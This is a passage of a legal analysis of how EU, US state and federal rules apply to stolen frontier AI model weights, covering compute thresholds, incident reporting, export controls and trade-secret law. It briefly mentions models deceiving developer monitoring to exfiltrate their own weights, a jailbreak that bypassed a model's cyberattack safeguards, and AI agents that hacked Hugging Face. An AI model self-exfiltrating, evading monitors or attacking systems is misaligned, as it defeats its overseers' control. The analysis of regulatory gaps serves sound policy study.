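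The narrow reading is better. The definition refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and those words would add almost nothing if another company's training run could satisfy them. The broad reading would also cover many people whom nobody meant to regulate. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024. If training an openly released model took more than 10^26 operations, each hobbyist who adapted it could become a frontier developer.

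The narrow reading has a drawback too. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and another adds 9×10^25 more. The result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing power to be its developer. Lawmakers evidently included the fine-tuning clause to stop people from splitting up training, and the broad reading would serve that purpose here.

Commentary doesn't settle the question. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) says that the compute figure for a frontier model is cumulative and includes fine-tuning, which is true on either reading. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's frontier developers as those that have trained or begun to train a frontier model, and leaves out the condition about the person's own compute. The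 same dispute arises in New York. Illinois's shorter wording removes one argument for the narrow reading, but it still describes someone who trains a model using the threshold amount of computing power.

If the broad reading prevailed, the US company would become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the leaked weights on its own documents. It would have to report critical safety incidents, and its engineers would gain SB 53's whistleblower protections. It would not have to publish a transparency report for a new deployment, because the act defines deploying as making a model available to a third party. It would face no civil penalty under the act unless its revenue exceeded $500 million.

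### The Commerce proposal and SB 1047

The rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have been simpler to apply. It covered a training run of more than 10^26 operations and defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the executive order behind the rule did not say how fine-tuning counted towards the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, the US company would have had to report if it used more than 10^26 operations to train the stolen model further in a single run. The original developer's run would not have counted towards that total, and several smaller runs apparently would not have required a report.

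California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations created a new covered model and counted as a developer. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the final bill also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. At 2024 prices, 3×10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million, so a holder of stolen weights who reached the compute threshold would also have met the cost condition.

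This rule was clearer than SB 53's clause because a holder could check its own compute against a fixed number without knowing anything about the original training run. That number was close to the EU's one-third of the original model's training compute for a model that had only just passed 10^26, but only a tenth for the larger model in the worked case. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) see the appeal of a separate threshold for models already above the main one, because modest further development can change them substantially.

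### Training a new model on the stolen model's outputs

A thief can also leave the stolen weights unchanged and distill the model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The thief did develop this smaller model, so anyone who sells it in the EU under their own name is its provider. Whether the stricter duties also apply depends on its size.

Under the European Commission's annex, the thief can ignore the 3×10^26 FLOP that trained the teacher but must count the compute spent generating private training data, including any text it discards. Take a student model with 50 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens that the stolen model wrote:

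- Training the student takes 6 × (5×10^10) × 10^12 = 3×10^23 FLOP.
- Generating the trillion tokens takes 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.3×10^24.
- If the thief generates ten trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, generation takes 10^25 FLOP and the total is 1.03×10^25.

The last total is just above the threshold for systemic risk, almost entirely because it includes the compute used to generate text that the thief then discarded. If the thief published the training data, they could leave out the generation compute and report only 3×10^23. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data, but this reason hardly applies to the person who generated the data.

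Pistillo and Villalobos describe a similar loophole: a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a smaller student model. A thief gets such a teacher without paying for it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student whose teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold about tenfold for models made this way. The first rule would also cover the thief, because it depends on how much compute went into the teacher, not on who supplied it.

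Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train a teacher model as part of a project's compute. Their principle covers compute that a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, and they exempt open resources that it gets free from others. A stolen teacher fits neither category, because the thief incurred none of the compute used to train it and nobody released the model openly.

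SB 53's clause covers changes to a preceding model but does not mention training a new model on its outputs. New York's RAISE Act, as originally passed, counted a model as a frontier model if someone produced it by distilling a larger frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, or about 7×10^24 operations at 2024 prices. An earlier version in the State Senate's records defined distillation by the use of a larger model or its output, and the definition did not require that the user have permission.

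Even so, the act would have covered few thieves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that a "large developer" also needed to have spent a total of over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A thief who distilled one stolen model for $7 million would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The amended act dropped the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

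### How much compute post-training takes

Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of post-training (any training after the pre-training run) for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the compute used for pre-training. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training, a quarter of the amount it used on pre-training.

In the worked case, 1% of the original compute is 3×10^24 FLOP, slightly below the EU fallback. A holder who added a quarter of the original compute would use 7.5×10^25 FLOP, still under the EU's one-third test and the 10^26 threshold in the American rules. So a thief could give the model a round of reasoning training as intensive as DeepSeek's without becoming a provider, if the thief could show how much compute the original run used. These figures date from 2025, and developers publish few others. The Commission expects more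 modifiers to cross its threshold as they use more compute.

The table shows whether further training of the stolen model would make the holder a regulated developer. The EU columns assume that the holder sells the modified model in the Union, and the Commerce column assumes that the holder is a US company.

| Holder's further training (FLOP) | EU, original figure known | EU, fallback | SB 53, own compute only | SB 53, original run included | Proposed Commerce rule | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
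|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 10^22 (about $7,000) | No | No | No | Yes, if material | No | No |
| 3×10^24 (1% of the original) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5×10^24 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3×10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7.5×10^25 (a quarter of the original) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1.2×10^26 in one run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

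## What the original developer must report about a theft

Someone who only runs stolen weights has almost nothing to report under these laws, and someone who trains the weights further can often avoid being covered too. A government is more likely to learn of a theft from the original developer. In the EU, a developer that has signed the Commission's code of practice should report the theft of its weights within five days. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer normally has to report a theft only after someone has died or been injured.

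### Article 55 and recital 115

Article 55 puts extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, and two of these duties are relevant to theft. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, a provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It must also track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

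The Act's preamble mentions theft only as a matter of security. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, a provider's protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and "model theft", and could involve securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The recital's sentence on reporting applies when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". That does not cover the copying itself, because someone who copies a file is not developing the model and is not yet using it.

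Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four consequences, which do not include theft. The four are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

On the wording of the Act alone, a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is probably not a serious incident. A regulator could argue that the theft itself is serious harm to property, since renting the chips to train the model in the worked case would have cost about $210 million. But the developer still has its weights and has lost only its exclusive use of them. The break-in also happened in the developer's computer network, so it is not obviously an incident "of an AI system".

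Official guidance doesn't settle the point. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes draft guidance on a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems. In the draft, the European Commission (2025) says the guidance does not cover the duty in Article 55.

### The Code of Practice and its security goal

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. The Code is voluntary. Providers can follow it to show that they comply with Article 55, but those that don't must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

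Commitment 6, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders, as well as outside attackers who don't work for a state. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with strong attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

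A foreign intelligence service can spend far more than that. The goal covers such a service only as one of the "other expected threat actors", but a frontier developer could hardly claim that it didn't expect a foreign intelligence service to be interested. The developer must describe its goal and defences to the AI Office in a Model Report before placing the model on the market.

The Code exempts signatories from Commitment 6 for any model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption does not require that the owner published those weights. So if a thief posted the model from the worked case online, any signatory could, on a literal reading, claim the exemption for its weaker models.

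### Whether exfiltration alone counts in the EU

Measure 9.3 of the Code gives a signatory five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary extends this phrase to weights taken by "an unauthorised actor", so it covers human thieves as well as a model that copies out its own weights. The deadline is two days if the model's involvement led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days if it led to a death, and 15 days if it led to other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

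The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

A developer that did not want to report a theft could make two arguments from the text. First, the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the listed harms. Second, the five-day rule applies where the model's involvement "led to" the breach, which better describes a model that helps itself escape than one that thieves take.

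The case for reporting is stronger, at least for a signatory. The Code's drafters put exfiltration on the list and defined it to include theft by outsiders, which would make little sense if they had meant only thefts that had already caused a death or a blackout. Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to read the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, and a voluntary code cannot broaden the Act's definitions. A signatory that did not report a theft would anger the AI Office but might still win in court.

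Even then, the developer would have trouble hiding the theft for long. The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and a theft without injury fits that description. The Code gives a near miss as an example of a reason to update the Model Report, if it materially undermines the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable. A developer whose case rested on keeping the weights secure would have to revise it. The developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to make the revision, and must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days.

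Recent practice suggests that companies read the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had notified the AI Office when its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but had filed no report about agents that targeted RubyGems, a software registry. It added that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Neither the Hugging Face nor the RubyGems incident involved stolen weights. The Commission may soon clarify its position, as it could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

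A theft before release raises another doubt, because the developer might argue that it is not yet the model's provider. A signatory to the Code would find this hard to argue, since the Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before it reaches the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. The argument is stronger for a developer that has not signed the Code and has no plans for the model in Europe.

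### The contents of an EU report

The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

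Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days after that. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the risks. Nobody can take back a stolen file, so a developer could argue that it has resolved the theft by fixing the vulnerability in its network. The AI Office could reply that the stolen copy is still a risk. If the developer's view prevails, it can stop sending updates while the thief is still using the model.

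None of this becomes public automatically. Article 55 makes the information subject to the Act's confidentiality rules. Under the Code, signatories are expected to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, and only where necessary to deal with systemic risk. They may remove details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. Samwald and colleagues add that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may be less reassuring than it seems, because a report of stolen weights also gives the Commission a reason to ask whether the developer's security was adequate.

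*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the relevant chapter, Safety and Security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. If thieves took weights from one of those three, only Article 55 itself would apply. It does not define "without undue delay", and the definition of what must be reported probably excludes the theft.

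### "Critical safety incident" in the three states

California requires frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident". The definition, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, has four parts:

1. Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
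4. A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's amended act uses the same definition, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) finds the same four parts in the Illinois law. So in all three states, a developer does not have to report a theft if someone copies the weights and nobody is hurt. But if a model deceived its developer's monitoring to copy itself out, the incident could be reportable at once, because the fourth part does not require an injury.

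A theft by humans can become reportable without an injury in only one case. The second part could apply if the stolen copy carried out an autonomous cyberattack that did more than $1 billion in damage and the developer's storage of the weights materially contributed to that damage.

The table compares the duties as they apply to stolen weights.

| | EU, Code signatory | California | New York | Illinois |
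|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Exfiltration, on the better reading of the Code | Exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | Same as California | Same as California |
| What the developer must know | That its model was involved, or a reasonable suspicion | That the incident has happened | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Supervising office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency |
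| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | None separately | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Read literally, the 24-hour rule does not require a warning about a stolen model when it would help most, which is before anyone is hurt. The rule requires a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if it finds that a critical safety incident is about to kill or badly hurt someone. But a theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it has injured someone. If the thief emailed the developer and threatened to use the model to poison a city's water supply the next day, the rule would not apply, because nobody would have been hurt yet. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, and a court might well read the rule more generously.

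The states require much less information than the EU. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a report in New York must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

New York exempts these reports from its public-records law, though the office may share them with other government bodies. From 2028, the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's law also keeps individual reports confidential.

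### New York's original definition

New York nearly adopted a rule that would have required developers to report a theft earlier. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 appears to have listed theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable "safety incident" even if no one had been injured. A theft would have qualified if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, the bill's term for a catastrophe, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report it.

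Governor Hochul's negotiated amendments replaced that definition with California's list of incidents, including its injury condition. The motive seems to have been uniformity rather than any particular view about theft. Morrison Foerster says the amendments could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states at once. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, but the injury that makes a theft reportable may happen years later, if it happens at all.

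The injury condition keeps trivial incidents from becoming reportable. California's definition also covers unauthorised "access" to weights, so without some limit, a developer would have to report an employee who opened the wrong folder. New York's original bill instead required an increased risk of critical harm. That was a better test for finding stolen copies, because it would have excluded the employee's mistake but included the theft of almost any frontier model.

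### Published frameworks and unreleased weights

Large frontier developers in the three states do have to publish plans for guarding against theft, because their published frameworks must cover the security of "unreleased model weights". If customers can use a model only through an online service, its weights presumably still count as unreleased, because nobody outside the company may download them.

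A framework describes precautions, so it need not mention that they failed. But if a theft leads the developer to make a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change. Readers might suspect a theft if the company suddenly rebuilt its controls on access to weights, although the justification could be as general as "evolving threats".

A large frontier developer can also bind itself to report more than the three laws require, because each law penalises it for failing to follow its own framework. The laws don't require a developer to promise in its framework to tell the state about any theft of weights, but the Attorney General could enforce such a promise if the developer made one.

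In all three states, a developer can therefore legally stay silent about a theft that causes no injury. But if it falsely claimed in public that its weights had never left its control, it would risk breaching the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### A theft noticed the next day

Suppose thieves copy the model in the worked case on 1 March 2027, when all three state laws are in force. Its developer has revenues above $500 million, sells the model in the EU and has signed the Code. The developer discovers the break-in on 2 March, and nobody is injured in the following year.

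In Europe, the developer's first report is due by 7 March, and updates are due by 4 April, 2 May and 30 May. If the developer decides on 1 June that it has resolved the incident, its final report is due by 31 July. If it never treats the incident as resolved, it will have sent twelve updates by 1 March 2028. If it takes the narrow view of "serious incident", the AI Office may receive only a revised Model Report.

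In the United States, the theft never triggers a deadline under the state laws. The developer might voluntarily call the FBI. If its shares trade on a US exchange, securities rules require it to tell investors about a cyberattack it judges material, generally within four business days of that judgement. A privately held developer does not have this duty.

A later injury would create a duty to report. Suppose the foreign seller's chatbot gives a customer instructions for making a toxic gas, and the gas injures several people. On 20 September 2027, police show the developer evidence that the chatbot runs on the stolen weights. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by 23 September and to California by 5 October. Those states would first hear of the theft more than six months after the developer did. Without the police, the developer might never have connected the injuries to the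 theft, because customers' conversations with the seller's chatbot don't pass through the developer's systems.

### A theft never noticed

A developer that never notices the break-in has nothing to report, because every deadline depends on what it discovers, learns or suspects. None of the laws sets a date by which it ought to have known. The Commission could still penalise inadequate security under Article 55, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

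The developer might learn of the theft from someone else. The Code requires signatories to watch police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report them. New York's office must also accept reports from the public. In Europe, a security researcher who recognised the model in a suspicious chatbot could start the five-day period by telling the developer. In New York, the researcher could report it to the office, but the developer would still not have to report the theft unless there had been an injury.

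| Government | On 1 March 2028, if the developer noticed on 2 March 2027 | On 1 March 2028, if it never noticed |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The date and method of the theft as far as the developer knows them, and its response; possibly only a revised Model Report | The model's training compute and the developer's description of its security |
| California | The published framework and any material changes to it | The published framework |
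| New York | Same as California, plus the developer's registration | The published framework and the registration |
| Illinois | The registration and, since January 2028, the framework | The registration and the framework |
| US federal government | Whatever the developer volunteers or tells investors | Nothing |

### What a notice reveals about the holder

A report to the AI Office identifies the stolen model, which helps an inspector who later finds an unlabelled file of weights. The developer can compare the file with its own copy, and the Commission can look up the training-compute figure of 3.0×10^26 FLOP that the developer reported before training.

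The report is much less informative about who has the copy. The developer's logs might show only that a terabyte went to a rented server abroad. Whoever controlled the server could have passed on the file that same day, and the developer's systems would have no record of further copies. Under the Code, the developer provides information only to the best of its knowledge, so a report can be complete without naming a thief.

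A notice may raise suspicion about the foreign intelligence service but is unlikely to prove anything, since the service doesn't offer the model to anyone, which leaves investigators no product to examine. The foreign seller is easier to find, because once the Commission knows which model was stolen, it can test unfamiliar chatbots and ask the developer whether their answers resemble those of the stolen model.

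The US company with the leaked copy would probably not appear in any report, because it obtained the weights from someone else after the break-in and never accessed the developer's network. Even if it knows whose model it is running, none of these laws requires it to tell the developer or the government.

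## Export controls and criminal law on stolen weights

Export controls restrict the movement of an item, regardless of who made it. A controlled machine tool needs a licence to leave the United States whether the manufacturer, a dealer or a thief is shipping it. For four months in 2025, a US government rule treated the weights of frontier models the same way, with a compute threshold that applied regardless of who held the weights. Criminal laws on theft and hacking also apply to a thief, and they have no compute threshold.

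### Four kinds of transfer

The Export Administration Regulations are the main US controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The regulations can require a licence for four kinds of transfer:

- An *export* means sending or taking an item out of the United States by any means. Downloading weights from a server in California to a machine abroad is an export.
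- A *reexport* means sending the item from one foreign country to another.
- An *in-country transfer* is a change in the item's user or use within one foreign country.
- A *deemed export* is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats this as a shipment to the person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons.

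The regulations also treat causing a release of technology to oneself like sending it to someone else, so an intruder who downloads a controlled file with a stolen password can't argue that only the file's owner could have exported it.

### A compute threshold attached to the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The operation count included fine-tuning but not collecting and curating training data.

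The entry applied regardless of who had trained the model. The weights in the worked case, trained with 3×10^26 operations, would have been a controlled item on both the original developer's servers and a thief's hard drive. Further training by the thief would only have raised the operation count.

However, the control would not have covered a smaller model distilled from the original. The 50-billion-parameter student in the earlier distillation example took at most about 10^25 operations to train, so its weights would have been well below the threshold.

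The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for controlling weights. Producing them takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, while a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or easier to reverse-engineer. Someone who has the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. Because anyone can copy a file, one diversion could spread a model permanently. The Bureau put no new restrictions on using a model through an API. It excluded models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because their weights were already stored around the world.

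A companion provision covered weights that foreign companies trained outside the United States on advanced chips subject to US export rules. If a French developer had trained a model above the threshold on such chips, a thief who sent the weights from Paris to Moscow would have needed a US licence.

### Exceptions to the control

The rule required a licence for every destination. The Bureau would normally have refused applications for most countries and approved them for 18 listed partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Taiwan.

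An exception let companies based in the United States or one of those 18 places receive weights without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, as long as they had taken specified security measures. They also did not need a licence to give their foreign employees access to the weights.

The Bureau exempted published models and versions of them given further training, up to 2×10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert such a model.

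A leak could have undone much of the control. The regulations generally treat technology as published once the public can access it without restriction, for instance on an open website, and the Bureau did not mention the owner's consent when it explained these exemptions. If a thief had posted the weights from the worked case online, the model would arguably have become exempt, as would closed models that needed less than roughly 3×10^26 operations to train. The Bureau could reasonably have replied that a thief cannot publish what belongs to someone else, but the general definition of "published" gives that position little support.

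### A thief, a knowing recipient and the victim

A thief who copied the weights to a foreign country would have exported them without a licence. A wilful violation of the export regulations carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A US citizen who copied the file and kept it in the United States would not have exported it. A foreign engineer at the developer's American office who did the same would probably not have broken the rule either, unless they sent the file abroad, because the rule exempted releases to the foreign employees of US companies.

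The regulations also forbid anyone to buy, store, use or pass on an item knowing that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, so a recipient can't escape liability by avoiding the facts.

Strictly, the recipient must know about the illegal export, not just the theft. But someone who knew that a foreign group had stolen a frontier model's weights could hardly have believed that the thieves had applied for an export licence. The foreign seller would therefore have been liable if it had knowingly bought the weights from the thieves. Its sales of online access would not have been exports under the Diffusion Rule, but running the service would have meant using an illegally exported item.

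The US company's legal position would have depended on the route the leaked file took. If the weights had never left the country, no illegal export would have occurred, and the company could have let its foreign engineers use them. If the company had downloaded them from a foreign server after an illegal export, it would have been storing and using weights that it knew, or very probably knew, someone had exported illegally.

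A developer whose weights were stolen would have had few duties. This rule did not require a developer to get a licence to keep its weights in the United States, or to secure them there. Companies that discover an export violation can disclose it, but the regulations do not generally require them to. A developer that stored weights abroad under the exception would have had to meet the exception's security conditions, some of which had a compliance date of January 2026. If thieves had taken the weights from a poorly protected foreign data centre, the developer could have faced penalties for its own export.

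### Rescission in May 2025

Exporters never had to comply with the control on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule, promised a formal notice of rescission and said it would issue a replacement later.

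More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described this as a policy of non-enforcement, while the Harvard Law Review called the rule rescinded. Either way, the government was no longer applying a compute-based licence requirement to weights.

The wider export regulations remain in force and could still apply to a theft. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that weights fit export control better than anything else about a model, because they are "the actual technology item itself". If so, sending unpublished weights to certain users can already be illegal. Section 744.22, for example, requires a licence to supply any item covered by the regulations to military intelligence agencies in listed countries, including China and Russia. This rule would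 apply to a thief who knowingly supplied weights to such an agency, regardless of the model's training compute. It would not cover civilian intelligence agencies or those of unlisted countries.

### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, and for giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

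The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein reports two accounts of it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

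The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for something the regulations did not previously restrict. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

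Commerce gave two legal grounds for the ban. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in the listed countries. The second ground fits poorly because the ban also covered Canadians and Anthropic's own staff.

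Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised similar objections in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process required for controls on emerging technology, what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities.

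On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the requirement for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the new letter exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

Commerce withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

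### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic's customers sent prompts to its servers and got answers back without ever receiving the models' weights, but Commerce treated this access as a transfer of the model. Mayer Brown points out that the Bureau took the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the Bureau did not already have it.

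Harvard Law Review also compares hosted models with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. Giving someone object code does not count as a release, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. It would be odd to treat access to a hosted model more strictly, since the user gets neither its code nor its weights.

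Commerce has two possible replies. Customers can distil a hosted model from its answers, so access can transfer some of the model's abilities. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop equipment for cyberattacks. The second reply seems stronger, but it would justify controls only on particular answers, not on all use of a model. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

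The dispute over whether online access to a model is a transfer of the model hardly affects the thief who takes the weights, because copying a technology file out of the country is an export on either view. It matters more for the foreign seller, who could be making a new reexport whenever a customer in another country logs in if access is a transfer. On the traditional view, the model's answers to customers are not exports of the model.

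### A letter that the thief never received

An "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department binds only the company that receives it, whereas an entry on the control list binds everyone who handles the item. Under such a letter, Anthropic needed a licence from 12 to 26 June 2026 to let its own foreign engineers use Mythos 5. If foreign thieves had copied the weights during that period and sent them abroad, the letter would not have required them to get a licence.

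A prosecutor might argue that the thieves had notice anyway, since Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. This argument is weak because the government can impose a requirement by individual notice only by informing the person concerned, and reading about someone else's letter in the news is not the same as being informed by the government. The prosecutor would do better to rely on the general ban on supplying military intelligence users, if the thieves had such a customer.

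The Commerce Department could send the US company a letter requiring a licence before any export of the leaked weights, but it would first have to know that the company had them. The company could then comply by keeping the weights in the country.

### Trade secret theft, economic espionage and computer intrusion

Federal criminal law can apply to stolen weights whether or not the government has put them on an export control list. Under trade secret law, a company's information qualifies for protection if it is valuable because it is secret and the company has taken reasonable measures to protect that secrecy. The weights of a closed frontier model should easily qualify, unless the developer was very careless.

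| Offence | Prohibited conduct | What else prosecutors must prove | Can it cover a later recipient? | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Stealing, copying, sending or receiving the secret without permission | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer harm | Yes, if the recipient knows that someone stole it | 10 years |
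| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) | Much the same conduct | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it, will benefit | Yes, if the recipient knows that someone stole it | 15 years |
| Computer intrusion (18 U.S.C. § 1030) | Getting information by entering a computer without authorisation, or going beyond one's authorised access | Intent to enter without authorisation or go beyond it | Only if the recipient took part in the intrusion | Usually 5 years for a first offence committed for financial gain |

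Economic espionage is the charge that best fits the foreign intelligence service. American prosecutors can charge foreigners if part of the crime took place in the United States, as in a theft from a server there, but they would have trouble arresting officers who never travelled abroad. The foreign seller would face trade secret charges if it stole the weights or bought them knowing they were stolen. It would also have committed computer intrusion if it broke into the developer's network.

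The US company did not break in, so it did not commit computer intrusion. It could still be guilty of a trade secret offence if it knew the weights were stolen, meant to profit from them and knew this would harm the developer. It would not be guilty if it honestly believed the release was lawful. It would have a better defence if the weights had already spread so widely that they were no longer secret.

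An employee who takes weights may avoid a computer intrusion charge. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person does not exceed authorised access merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. If an engineer's job includes opening the weights, copying them for a competitor may be trade secret theft but not computer intrusion.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

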